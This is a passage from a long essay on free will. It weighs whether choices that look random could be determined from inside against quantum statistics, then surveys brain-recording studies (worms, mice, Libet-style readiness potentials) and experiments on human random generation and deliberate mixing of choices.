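The reason could instead be part of the physical state that determines the odds. Her brain would be in a different state on mornings with a meeting, and the chance of tea might be 0.3 on those mornings and about 0.87 on the others, which still averages 0.7. This is a sensible account of how reasons influence choices, but in it the reason only sets the odds. It doesn't explain why she had tea on one of the mornings when the chance was 0.3.

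In the other case, the reason comes into existence only with the choice, as the determining factor does in Whitehead's events and in Masi's idea of a will that causes itself. The chance of tea can then be 0.7 whatever was true beforehand, because the reason did not yet exist. But then nothing earlier determined the choice, and it is hard to say what "determined from inside" adds to "random". Physics would also fix the odds of each reason arising. Across many identical mornings, a reason for tea would arise in about 70% and a reason for coffee in the rest, and she could not influence these proportions.

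Schrödinger made a related argument in his BBC talk. Someone may deliberate long and painfully before deciding to say a name he has been keeping secret, and this deliberation involves billions of brain cells. If it determines what the crucial electrons do, they are no longer exempt from physical causes, and there is no longer a reason to invoke them. If it doesn't, the electrons would have to do all the thinking and weighing of motives on their own, which he called absurd.

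Placing the reason for a choice outside time, as Immanuel Kant did with the will, doesn't help if anyone could learn the reason before the choice is made. Mara can tell Ben on Monday night that she will want coffee on Tuesday because of her meeting. If she is always right about herself, Ben has a better forecast than 0.7, even if her reason is outside time.

### A picture on a box of particles

In "Causality and Determination", her 1971 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe answered the statistics objection with an imaginary glass box. The box is full of millions of tiny coloured particles and is constantly shaken. People who study the particles discover statistical laws for how they move and form small patches of colour. But anyone who looks at the box can always read the word "Coca-Cola" on one of its sides, in letters that vary in size, position and colour.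 Anscombe thought it far from clear that whatever causes the word to appear would have to break the statistical laws.

Anscombe meant the word to represent an action. A person can perform the same action through very different physical events, just as the word can appear in different sizes and places. Mara can fill the kettle halfway or to the top, and put the tea bag in before or after the water. The statistics objection assumes that having tea always corresponds to the same kind of physical event, so that having it too often distorts that event's statistics. Anscombe found this assumption very implausible.

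But she only described the box, which doesn't show that it is possible. In 2022 Müller simulated one on a computer. His box has 125,000 cells (50 × 50 × 50), each holding a purple or a yellow particle, with about one yellow to every four purple. At each of ten million steps, the program picks two neighbouring cells at random and exchanges their contents about 75% of the time. With no outside cause at work, the program made 7,524,081 exchanges, and no recognisable pattern formed.

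Müller then added an outside cause that moves purple particles to one side of the box whenever a purple particle meets a yellow one. The colours separated, but the number of exchanges fell to 6,506,518, or 65%. A cause like this breaks the box's statistical laws, so Müller agrees that the objection works against some wills.

The third box has a subtler cause, which draws peace signs on the surface. It finds places where the random pattern already resembles a peace sign and works on six of them at a time. There it allows exchanges that improve the likeness and blocks nearly all others. When a sign is about 98% complete, the cause lets it dissolve and starts another elsewhere. The program completed eight signs and made 7,522,410 exchanges, again about 75%. The exchanges were also spread over the cells much as they were in the first box. Müller estimates that a given random arrangement of the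 box has about a one in 10⁶⁰ chance of showing such a sign.

The simulation shows that an outside cause can produce a picture and leave certain totals unchanged. Whether it leaves the statistical laws unchanged depends on what those laws include. Müller counts only the number of exchanges and their distribution over the cells. The cause acts in six places, which together cover about 2% of the cells. Someone watching one of these places would see that exchanges that improve the sign always go ahead and exchanges that spoil it almost never do, whereas the law for the rest of the box gives both a 75% chance.

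Müller grants that there must be such differences among the particles, since there could be no picture without them, but he replies that people have only inferred them from the picture and never found them directly. He adds that a living body constantly exchanges energy and matter with its surroundings, so correlations would be much harder to track there than in a sealed box. That is a good reason to think nobody would notice a will of this kind. But the statistics objection is about whether the will would break the laws, and it could do so unnoticed.

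### Choosing the order

Clarke gave a different reply in 2010. Laws of chance don't require, "for any finite number of trials, a precise distribution of outcomes", or any particular order of outcomes. Salom relies on the same freedom. So Mara could choose which mornings to have coffee, as long as she had it about 30% of the time.

To find out how much this freedom matters, Masi (2024), in *Quantum Indeterminacy and Libertarian Panpsychism*, simulated an experiment in which light passes through two narrow slits and forms bright and dark bands on a detector. Quantum theory gives the probability that a photon, a single particle of light, will land at each position, but not where the next one will land. The simulated detector has 1,571 positions, which Masi calls channels, and records 20,000 photons.

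Masi connected the detector to a dot on a screen. A photon in one bright band moves the dot left, and a photon in another moves it right. A photon in the central band moves it up or down, depending on which half it lands in. The probability is about 24% each for left and right, and about 17% each for up and down. The remaining 18% of photons leave the dot where it is. In an ordinary run, the dot wanders and is unlikely to reach a point picked beforehand.

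Masi then imagined a demon that can rearrange when the photons arrive, but not how many arrive in each channel. The demon wants to move the dot to a point 50 units to the right of its start and 50 units up. Masi shuffled the arrival times at random until he found an order that worked, which did not take many attempts. In that order, the dot reached the target at step 10,091, and the number of photons in every channel was unchanged. Masi concludes that an agent could steer events in this way without violating any statistical law.

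If all 20,000 steps take place, the demon can choose the dot's path but not its endpoint, because adding the same movements in a different order gives the same sum. Similarly, if Mara had to have exactly 300 coffees in 1,000 mornings and had drunk them all by morning 800, she would have to drink tea for the last 200, even if she wanted coffee. The demon also starts with a complete list of photons, while Mara has to choose Tuesday's drink without knowing what she will drink on Wednesday.

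A more serious problem is that quantum theory predicts more than the totals. Masi writes that no physical law concerns the order of the outcomes, which is true in the sense that every order is possible. But when physicists prepare each particle separately and in the same way, the theory implies that the results are independent, so one result doesn't change the chances of the next. *Probability and Chance* explains that the law of large numbers relies on this independence.

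If Mara had all 700 teas first and then all 300 coffees, her totals would still match the probabilities exactly, but coffee would follow coffee 299 times, where independent choices would give about 90. An observer would see that these were not independent choices, each with a 30% chance of coffee. Masi partly acknowledges this in a footnote, where he says a strictly alternating sequence can count as random as long as it doesn't turn up more often than chance allows.

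The order Masi chose would pass such a test. It came from the same random shuffling as the orders he rejected, and nothing about it looks unusual except that the dot goes through the target. So he is right that one carefully chosen order can serve a purpose and still look typical.

An agent, however, has one purpose after another. Suppose one random path in ten passes through any given target. If the dot reaches the target once, that needs no explanation. But if Ben writes down a new target every day for ten days, the chance that a random dot reaches all of them is one in ten billion. If the dot did so, each day's photons could pass every test of randomness on their own, and Ben would still know that something was steering the dot, because the results match his list.

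The same goes for Mara. Suppose she has early meetings on 300 scattered mornings and her will places her 300 coffees on exactly those mornings. An observer without her calendar sees a 30% chance of coffee and no pattern, while an observer with the calendar sees that she has coffee on every meeting day and on no other day. Reordering the outcomes has not avoided the timing problem, because if the order serves her reasons, someone who knows those reasons can predict it.

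Weaker steering takes longer to detect. If she has coffee on 40% of meeting days and about 26% of other days, the total is still 300. She has 120 coffees on the 300 meeting days, while chance alone would produce about 90, and nearly always between 66 and 114. An observer with the calendar could be fairly sure of the connection after 1,000 mornings but not after 100. Some choices, such as whether to marry a particular person, come up only once and have no statistics of their own. A will that acted only rarely could therefore go undetected indefinitely, though this is no reason to think one exists.

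The steering can stay undetectable only if it serves purposes that no observer can ever learn. Observers can usually learn people's purposes, because people talk about them, write them in calendars and explain them afterwards.

### A different measurement each time

Kastner (2016) argued in *The Born Rule and Free Will* that agent causation need not be lawless, and she has since developed the idea in a model of a bacterium. If the bacterium goes right a thousand times but rarely uses the same combination of molecule, state and measurement twice, she argues, it never builds up a record that conflicts with the Born rule. She concedes that repeated choices could produce a noticeable deviation in her model, which has only three molecules, but she relies on real cells having vastly more combinations.

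Variety makes a deviation from the predicted statistics harder to notice, but it doesn't prevent one. An insurance company that never insures two identical houses can still add up the chance of fire in each and compare the sum with the number of fires. Similarly, if a bacterium makes 1,000 different measurements, each with a 70% chance of coming out "right", quantum theory predicts about 700 moves to the right. The chance that all 1,000 come out that way is about one in 10¹⁵⁵, so if it happened, it would be strong evidence against the Born rule, even though no measurement was repeated.

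Kastner could avoid this objection by letting the cell choose the measurement instead of its result. The results of some measurements are certain in advance, so a cell that picked suitable ones could go right with any frequency and still obey the Born rule exactly. But the choice would then no longer take place in quantum randomness, and one would have to ask what determines which measurement the cell makes.

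### Choices without probabilities

These replies are all attempts to fit free choices to the probabilities. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson instead looks for physical events that have no probabilities. He calls the resulting unpredictability "Knightian freedom", after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty without any.

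A physicist has to know the quantum state to get a probability from the Born rule. Aaronson considers the possibility that some particles have carried undisturbed states since the early universe, states that nobody could have found out beforehand. If one of these states affected Mara's brain and helped to decide her drink, no one could have calculated a probability for her choice, such as 0.7, so physics would give no odds for it to violate.

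This is the best answer to the statistics objection because it explains why the odds are missing instead of just denying that they exist. By contrast, the agents in *How Free Will Could Will* (2012) follow no law, "not even of probability", but they act on the quantum states of molecules in the body. If a physicist could know those states, the Born rule would give probabilities for them, and the objection would apply again.

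Thyssen and Wenmackers think that libertarians need something like Aaronson's idea. They hold that a free person must be able to act otherwise without being bound by probabilities, and ordinary quantum theory doesn't allow this. They divide theories into four classes. Deterministic theories allow one future, and probabilistic theories allow several and give their probabilities. A third class lists the possible futures without giving probabilities, and a fourth doesn't list them all.

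The philosopher John Norton found an example of the third class in Newton's physics. If a ball rests on top of a frictionless dome with a certain shape, Newton's equations allow it to stay there forever or start sliding at any moment in any direction. They give no probabilities for these outcomes. The dome shows that a theory without probabilities is possible, but a ball that slides off for no reason is no better a model of a decision than a decaying atom.

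Two readers of Aaronson's blog raised difficulties with his proposal. One asked how anyone could tell an event without a probability from an ordinary chance event, if the two might look the same in any experiment. The other asked why the arrival of such a particle should count as anything more than sensory input. If light from deep space strikes Mara's eye and makes her think of coffee, the light has affected her choice, but it hasn't made the choice for her, and it is certainly not her will.

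An unknown state that dates from the early universe would also be an earlier cause outside Mara. Aaronson considers the suggestion, made earlier by the philosopher Carl Hoefer, that freedom might lie in the universe's starting conditions rather than in its laws. On this view, Mara's choice helps to determine those conditions rather than being determined by them. Nothing in known physics clearly rules this out, because many different starting conditions could have led to the same large-scale history up to breakfast. Aaronson is sceptical of the view. He addresses only unpredictability and says that other aspects of free will may lie outside science.

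## Recordings of brain activity behind apparently random behaviour

Nobody can calculate the quantum odds that Mara will have tea, but researchers can record part of a nervous system while an animal or a person acts, and check whether the recording predicts the behaviour better than outside circumstances do. If it does, some of the apparent randomness came from a bodily state that was hidden from outside observers. "Inside" here means the physical state of the nervous system.

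### Three switches in a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped the roughly 7,000 connections between them. As it crawls, the worm sometimes reverses and sets off in a new direction. It reverses less often when it smells something attractive and more often when the smell is removed. Even when an experimenter controls the smell exactly and makes it 1,000 times stronger than the weakest the worm can detect, they can predict only the probability that the worm will reverse on a given occasion.

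Gordus, Pokala and colleagues (2015), in *Feedback from Network States Generates Variability in a Probabilistic Olfactory Circuit*, traced the signal from the worm's nose towards its muscles to find where the uncertainty arises. They held worms in a tiny chamber, delivered one-minute pulses of an attractive odour, and watched individual neurons using a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. The sensory neurons reacted quickly every time, but three types of neuron further along the route, AIB, RIM and AVA, did not. These neurons switched between on and off states that lasted from a few seconds to several minutes. The odour tended to turn them off, either at once or after a delay, but sometimes it did not.

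The result depended on which switches were on when the odour arrived. Of the eight possible combinations, only three ever lasted more than ten seconds: all on, all off, and AIB on by itself. When AIB was on by itself, the odour always turned it off. When all three were on, the response was unreliable. So an observer who could see the switches could sometimes predict the result with certainty, while someone who knew only about the odour would have to guess.

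Gordus and colleagues then tested whether the state of these neurons causes the variation or merely accompanies it. They used tetanus toxin to block the chemical signals from RIM to other neurons. In these worms, over 80% of the neurons switched off rapidly when the odour arrived, and freely moving worms also responded to it more reliably. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because removing one source of variation made the response nearly deterministic.

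Gordus and colleagues give no single figure for how much of the worm's variability the three neurons explain. The neurons' state explains all of it when AIB is on alone and only part of it when all three are on. The recordings also don't show why a switch flips when it does. The lengths of the on and off periods follow an exponential distribution, as they would if a switch had the same chance of flipping in every second, but Gordus and colleagues point out that a random, chaotic or merely complicated mechanism could produce this distribution. Part of what needs explaining is therefore now the timing of the switches rather than the worm's response, much as the sleep rule moves the information in Mara's record from her cups to her nights.

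The worm's internal state can determine whether it responds, but nothing in the explanation resembles deliberation, either. Variable behaviour may still be useful to the worm. Gordus and colleagues cite Harsanyi's work on games to suggest that an animal with competitors can gain from being hard to predict. The state of the worm's switches could then play the same role as the private bonus in matching pennies.

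### Flies and mice

Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, tethered fruit flies and measured their attempts to turn while nothing around them changed. If simple random noise produced the turns, a turn would be equally likely at every moment, whatever the fly had just done, and only about one gap between turns in 22,000 would last at least ten times the average. The turns instead formed a fractal pattern, one that looks similar over short and long stretches of time. It resembled a Lévy flight, a random path with many small steps and a few enormous ones.

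This rules out one kind of randomness but not all randomness, since a Lévy flight is itself a chance process. Someone who knows the pattern can predict how often long gaps will occur, but not when the next one will start. Maye and colleagues also recorded the flies' behaviour but not their neurons, so the study has no record of brain activity that could explain any of the turns. The pattern is evidence that the fly's brain generates the variation rather than merely being subject to it.

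Mice trained to report which side of a screen a pattern is on make mistakes even when the pattern is easy to see. Researchers often attribute these mistakes to random lapses. In 2022, Zoe Ashwood, Jonathan Pillow and their colleagues analysed long records of such choices with a model in which a mouse can be in one of several hidden states. In one state, the mouse relied heavily on the pattern, while in others it favoured the left or the right. It stayed in a state for tens or hundreds of trials, and many of its mistakes came from the biased states. However, they inferred the states from the choices, not from brain recordings, and switches between states are still probabilistic in their model.

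Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, recorded activity across the cortex, the brain's outer layer. From these recordings they could predict, several seconds before any movement, actions that the mice began on their own. This shows that an action can have a long physical history even when nothing outside prompts it. But predicting that a mouse is about to act is different from predicting which of two things it will do.

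### Which button someone will press

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known attempt to predict which option a person will choose. Volunteers lay in a brain scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. On average they pressed about 22 seconds into the trial, and they usually reported deciding within the last second before the press.

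Soon and colleagues found that the choices looked random from outside, since each person pressed the same button in runs about as long as independent coin tosses would produce. This was partly by design, because they had tested 36 people, picked those who used the two buttons about equally without being told to, and analysed the data of 12.

A computer program then learned to tell apart the patterns of brain activity that came before left and right presses. In a region at the very front of the brain, the patterns contained information about the choice seven seconds before the person reported making it. The scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind neural activity by several seconds, so Soon and colleagues estimated that the true lead was up to ten seconds. A region towards the back of the brain also carried early information. Bode, He and colleagues later repeated the experiment with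 a stronger scanner and again found early information at the front of the brain (*Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, 2011).

*Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, a 2013 review, gives the accuracy of the predictions as 55–60%, compared with 50% for guessing. A choice between two equally likely buttons has one bit of uncertainty. A forecast that is right 60% of the time removes about 0.03 bits, and one that is right 55% of the time removes less than 0.01. The scan therefore left at least 97% of the uncertainty. For Mara, a forecast that was right 60% of the time would be less accurate than guessing tea every day.

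The 60% accuracy could arise in two ways. Early activity may tilt the choice slightly before something later settles it, perhaps by chance. Or the state of the brain may fix the choice completely ten seconds ahead, but the scanner records that state only coarsely. Soon and colleagues took one image every two seconds, and each point in an image averaged the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Accuracy above chance would be expected in either case, so it cannot show that the choice was already determined.

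The early activity might also be a trace of the previous choice. Soon and colleagues argued against this, citing among other things that runs of the same button looked like those of a tossed coin, and that about 12 seconds passed between the end of one trial and the first predictive activity of the next. But in 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska repeated the button task without a scanner and predicted choices about as accurately from people's earlier presses alone. A weak habit, such as a slight tendency to switch buttons, is hard to see in a chart of run lengths and would be enough to predict 55–60% of choices correctly. The brain has to store such a habit somewhere, so the scan may have picked up a real influence on the choice, but not an early decision.

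It is also unclear whether early brain activity commits a person to a choice. In a 2008 press release on the German science news service idw, John-Dylan Haynes, the senior member of Soon's team, said they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse a decision that these regions have prepared. Later experiments suggest that people can cancel a movement they have begun to prepare until about a fifth of a second before it starts.

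The decision to cancel an action has earlier causes, or at least earlier influences, as the decision to act does. In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) asked people either to press a key quickly at a signal or to hold back for a moment, and on some trials let them choose. Brain activity from just before the signal helped to predict their choice.

### When someone will move

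A person's timing can also look random. In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity, measurable on the scalp, that starts a second or more before people move of their own accord. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet asked people to move whenever they felt like it and to note the position of a fast clock hand when they first felt the urge. The build-up began at least 300 milliseconds before the reported urge, and many readers concluded that the brain decides before the person does.

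In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) gave Libet's task to 12 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could find the source of their seizures. They recorded 1,019 individual neurons or small clusters. The patients reported the urge about 0.2 seconds before pressing a key. One neuron began to fire faster about 0.7 seconds before the urge, going from 4 impulses a second to 12. Others slowed down.

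Fried and colleagues tested whether a program could distinguish brain activity shortly before the urge from activity one and a half to two and a half seconds before it. Guessing would again be right half the time. Using 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements, the program was right about 70% of the time one second before the urge and over 80% of the time 0.7 seconds before it. These figures correspond to 0.12 and 0.28 bits. The program's estimates of when the urge occurred were on average about 0.15 seconds too early, with a typical spread of 0.37 seconds.

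The result is far stronger than the button predictions, but the task was easier. Every recording ended in a movement, so the program only had to judge whether the movement was near. It also combined neurons from different patients as if they came from one brain. Only three other patients chose which hand to use. Their neurons predicted the hand well above chance, but that result came from only 83 neurons.

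### Fluctuations that reach a threshold

*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) offers another explanation of the build-up. The model works like a bath with a running tap and an open drain. The drain carries water away faster as the level rises, so the level settles a little below the rim, until eventually a wave spills over. The tap is the general instruction to move at some point, the waves are spontaneous fluctuations in brain activity, and a spill is a movement. In each short interval Δt, the level x changes by (I − kx)Δt plus a random amount, where I is the inflow and k the strength of the leak. Without the waves, the level would settle at I/k.

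Researchers obtain the readiness potential by lining up recordings of brain activity at the moment of movement and averaging backwards. The average can show a steady build-up lasting a second or two even if nothing in the brain had started to prepare the particular movement. The same would happen if someone filmed a thousand spills, lined up the films at the moment the water went over the rim, and averaged the water level. The average would rise smoothly towards the rim because each of these waves had to climb to it, and the films would not include the waves that rose and sank again.

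Schurger and colleagues chose the inflow, the leak and the height of the rim to fit how long people waited before moving. With the same three numbers, the model also reproduced the shape of the average build-up, accounting for 96% of its variation (r² = 0.96), though this figure doesn't apply to individual movements. In the model, the timing of each movement depends largely on the fluctuations, so nobody could use it to predict the next movement without measuring them.

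Schurger and colleagues also tested a new prediction in a second experiment, in which a click sometimes interrupted the wait before a press and people had to press as fast as they could. If brain activity is always fluctuating, some clicks will happen to come when it is near the threshold for movement, and those presses should be quick. The quickest third of the responses did follow a build-up that had begun before the click. People could not have been preparing for the click, because they could not foresee it, and the researchers discarded the 4% of trials in which someone reported being just about to move anyway. They add that the result shows only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations, not that it does.

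On this account, the start of the build-up is not a decision, so Libet's result no longer shows that the brain decides before the person does. The random amount in the model comes from a computer's number generator and stands for whatever the researchers did not model, as d does in the economist's model of Mara. That may be objective chance or the ordinary activity of millions of neurons that nobody recorded.

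Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, notes that fluctuations in brain activity are correlated over time, so the current level helps predict the level a moment later, and builds this into the model. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared actions that people started themselves with the same actions performed on instruction. Recordings from different trials grew more alike before the self-started actions. The model could reproduce this only if its input noise shrank as the action approached, which suggests that preparation is more orderly than random fluctuation alone.

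In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) argue that the evidence for a role of random fluctuations is only indirect, and that the steady inflow contributes more to the level of activity than the noise does. They also show that a different model fits similar data. In this model, activity climbs to the threshold in a straight line whose slope varies from trial to trial. Chance sets the slope, and the rest of the climb is deterministic. An observer who measured the slope early on could predict the moment of movement, whereas early measurements would help little in the bath model. How predictable the person is therefore depends on which model is correct, and the average curves are not enough to settle that.

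*Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) examined how the build-up relates to what people notice. The researchers told 24 people to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds, but to stop at once if they heard a tone and then say whether they had been preparing to move. Earlier studies had found a build-up before the tone when people said yes. Gavenas and colleagues separated out the trials in which people pressed because it was too late to stop, and found the build-up only in those trials. On the rest, this activity was no different whether people answered yes or no. So the early build-up does not mark the start of a conscious intention, though a drop in a faster brain rhythm over the motor cortex shortly before the tone was associated with saying yes.

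### Choices that matter to the chooser

In nearly all these experiments, people had no reason to press left instead of right, or now instead of a second later. Their choices were like Mara's when she reaches for one of two identical cups, not when she chooses between tea and coffee. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues compared the two kinds of choice. They showed 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks of trials, the charity a person picked would get $1,000. In others, each charity would get $500 whichever key the person pressed. The screens and keys were the same in both kinds of block.

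The participants had rated the charities beforehand. When the money depended on their choices, they chose in line with their ratings 91% of the time and took about 2.3 seconds. When it did not, they did so 52% of the time, close to chance, and took about one second. The readiness potential was clear before arbitrary presses but not reliably present before deliberate ones. Individually, 14 of the 18 participants showed a downward trend in voltage (the form the build-up takes on the scalp) before arbitrary presses, but only five did before deliberate ones.

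This fits the idea that fluctuations settle a choice when nothing else does, and it makes Libet's task a poor guide to choices for which people can be held responsible. However, it is harder to show that a signal is absent than that it is present. In one analysis, the data were about three times as likely if there was no readiness potential before deliberate choices as if there was one, which is moderate evidence. Other researchers have found a larger readiness potential before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones.

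Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, cite those results and add an experiment. Forty-nine adults picked one of two balloon colours for an imaginary party, or accepted the only colour on offer. They pressed the same key with the same finger as soon as they had decided, and reported the colour afterwards, so the recordings did not mix the choice of colour with the choice of a movement. Two brain signals rose to a fixed level before the key press, more steeply when people decided faster. The signals did not differ reliably between free and forced choices. Fong and colleagues conclude that free choices form by gradual accumulation, like judgements about what one sees.

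A model they discuss would reconcile this with the charity experiment. In this model, the same kind of accumulator runs in every case, but its input is mostly spontaneous fluctuations when the choice is arbitrary and mostly preferences and goals, with some noise, when the choice matters. The balloon experiment can't test this properly because no one cares much about the colour of an imaginary balloon. Another recent brain-scanning experiment, *Voluntary action as problem-solving*, comes a little closer to real deliberation. Its 26 participants solved puzzles that required them to plan several moves. Regions near the front of the brain were more active when participants worked out their own solutions than when they followed a prompt, and these regions overlapped with those involved in simple spontaneous movements. The result does not show how well this activity predicts a solution.

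The best forecast in any of these human experiments came from people's earlier ratings of the charities, not from brain recordings. The ratings predicted the charity chosen in 91% of deliberate choices, which provides about 0.56 of the one bit needed to specify each choice. They were right 99% of the time when the two ratings were far apart and 83% when they were close. To someone who never saw the ratings, the key presses would look much like coin tosses, since people used the left and right keys about equally. Here the fact that predicts the choice is also the chooser's reason for it, which is not true of what predicts a worm's switches or of a pattern of blood flow ten seconds before a press.

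The other 9% of choices went against the ratings. Some people may have changed their minds after rating the charities or pressed the wrong key, and chance events in the brain may have played a part. A better recording might account for more of these choices, but the rest could still have causes that nobody had recorded, since neuroscientists have no equivalent of Bell's test for a single brain.

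## Experiments on how people choose and explain their choices

Brain recording is one way to study what produces a choice that seems random. It is cheaper to have people choose many times, test how well someone else can predict their choices, and ask them what they were doing. Psychologists and economists have done this for decades, and some of their findings raise problems for the idea that a choice can look random to an observer while the chooser knows what determined it.

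### Trying to be random

Researchers often ask people to produce a random series of heads and tails, or of digits from 1 to 9. People do this badly. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* (Angelike and Musch, 2024) reports a basic consensus that such sequences contain systematic patterns, which make the next choice partly predictable. The best-known pattern is switching too often. The volunteers who typed 0s and 1s for the Bell tests switched so often that a program could have guessed 64% of the digits correctly by always choosing the opposite of the last one. That is more accurate than the forecasts of button presses from brain scans, though the people in the scanner were not trying to be random. It is still a weak forecast, because it removes only about 0.06 of the one bit of uncertainty in each digit.

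Each person also has patterns of their own. For *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences* (2012), Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues collected two sequences of 300 numbers from each of 20 people and searched them for favourite patterns that return with small changes, as when 3-4-5 comes back as 3-5-4. *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation* (2021) shows that researchers can identify people by the random digits they produce, even using only people's preferences for particular digits. The researchers checked whether the digits came from telephone numbers, postal codes or birthdates and found no sign that they did, so they think each person has their own procedure for generating digits.

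One explanation of these failures is that producing a random series takes effort, because people have to remember what they have just done and suppress their habits. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* (2016) cites evidence that damage to the frontal lobes makes people worse at it. In *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) try to explain why people are too erratic in many tasks that reward consistency, yet too predictable when asked to be random. They propose that in both cases the mind draws examples one at a time, each close to the last, and tends to keep moving in the same direction. Someone listing random heights who has just said 170 and 173 centimetres would therefore be more likely to say 175 next than 160.

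People do better against an opponent. In the 1950s, Bell Labs engineers David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built machines that played matching pennies against their colleagues. Shannon's machine distinguished only eight situations, based on whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether the player had switched sides in between. If the player had responded the same way the last two times a situation came up, the machine bet on that response again. Otherwise it played at random. Hagelbarger's machine, which was a little more complicated, won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53%. That edge is small, but a fair coin would almost never produce it over so many rounds.

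Psychologists now use computer versions of the game. In *Impulsivity and Emotional Dysregulation Predict Choice Behavior During a Mixed-Strategy Game*, players won or lost ten cents a round against a program that searched their past choices and results for habits. A player with no habits to exploit would win about half the rounds.

*Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity* (2021) compares how randomly people choose with and without an opponent. Participants made 200 choices between rock, paper and scissors as randomly as they could, played 200 rounds against a computer, and then repeated the first task. The researchers measured randomness by how far a computer could compress each sequence. Participants chose more randomly during the game, when their sequences were statistically indistinguishable from the output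 of a pseudorandom generator. Telling them that the computer was exploiting their patterns, so that they had to be random to win, brought no further improvement. The gain disappeared when the game ended.

Players therefore looked more random when they were trying to win than when they were trying to be random. This suggests that how random people look depends partly on what they are trying to do, which fits the idea that an agent can have reasons to be unpredictable. It doesn't show that the players had a reason for each choice of rock over paper.

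### Changing an answer on purpose

People also vary their choices when nobody asks them to. If an experimenter offers them the same two options again a few minutes later, they often pick the other one. Their tastes may have shifted, as Mara's do in the economist's model, or they may have weighed the options carelessly one of the two times, or they may want some of each.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tried to separate these explanations. They had 80 students in Los Angeles choose between lotteries that paid out in tokens worth five cents each. In one question, the first lottery paid 77 tokens one time in four and 38 otherwise, and the second paid 16 or 94 with equal chances. The experimenters paid each student for a single round picked at random, so students could not diversify their earnings by varying their choices.

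In the first part of the experiment, students answered ten such questions several times each, with other questions in between, and 90% of them changed at least one answer. Any of the explanations could account for this. In a later part, they answered the same question three times in a row, knowing in advance that they would. Tastes should not change within a few seconds, and students who answered carelessly should not weigh the same two lotteries afresh when the question is repeated. Yet 71% of the students gave different answers, almost always to questions where neither lottery was clearly better. They typically took seven seconds to answer a hard question the first time and two seconds for each repetition, about as long as it takes to move the mouse.

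Some questions offered a coin flip as a third option, for a fee of one token, and 29% of the students paid for it at least once. At the end, the experimenters asked students who had varied their answers in a row to explain why. Two assistants who did not know the study's purpose sorted the explanations. Of 52 such students, 41 had varied on purpose, six had changed their minds and one was indifferent. One student wrote, "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try."

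Wanting a mixture can make sense. A student who is unsure how much she dislikes risk might choose badly by always picking the safe lottery or always picking the risky one. Mixing them keeps her from relying on a single guess about her own taste for risk. When Agranov and Ortoleva raised the stakes tenfold in a short experiment with 26 other students, half still varied their answers. So did 34% of 47 students who chose between earlier and later payments, and 42% of 57 who divided money between themselves and two strangers.

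These students nearly fit the claim that a choice can look random from outside and be determined from inside. An observer sees inconsistent answers, but the students can explain why they were inconsistent. Their reason explains why they mixed their answers, but not why they gave a particular answer at a particular time. Someone who wants the safe lottery twice and the risky one once has no reason to take the risky one second rather than third. Similarly, Mara might have coffee now and then because she enjoys a change, which would explain why her record is mixed but not why she had coffee this Tuesday.

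It is also unclear how much ordinary inconsistency comes from a wish to randomize. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) accept that some people like to randomize when an experimenter makes it an obvious option. But they point out that the average payoffs of the two lotteries differed by at most 7.25 tokens in Agranov and Ortoleva's hard questions, and by at least 15 in the easy ones. When two options are nearly equal in value, a little noise in weighing them is enough to change the choice. They also note that telling people the questions would be repeated may have hinted that the experimenter expected varied answers.

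In a test of the idea, 103 students in Zurich each chose four times between the lotteries in each of 37 pairs, with the repetitions scattered. For each pair they then picked an urn of four balls, in which every ball stood for one of the lotteries. The urns offered every proportion that four choices could have produced. Students picked an urn containing both lotteries 945 times, and only 15% of those urns matched the proportions of their earlier choices. If they had made each earlier choice by drawing at random from the urn they preferred, about 40% would have matched. In 337 cases a student picked an even mixture, and in 181 of those the student had earlier chosen the same lottery all four times.

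In another of their experiments, 221 people could choose a coin flip that cost money. They took it only 4.5% of the time it was available, and 165 of them never did. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures* (2026), also concludes that noise accounts for most mixed choices and a real liking for mixtures for only a small proportion. But Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave people the same choice 20 times at once and found that those who mixed in one kind of decision also tended to mix in others, including games. So some people probably vary on purpose, and their habit seems to last. Noise still better explains most inconsistency, and the experiments do not show whether that noise is chance or has unmeasured causes.

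### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

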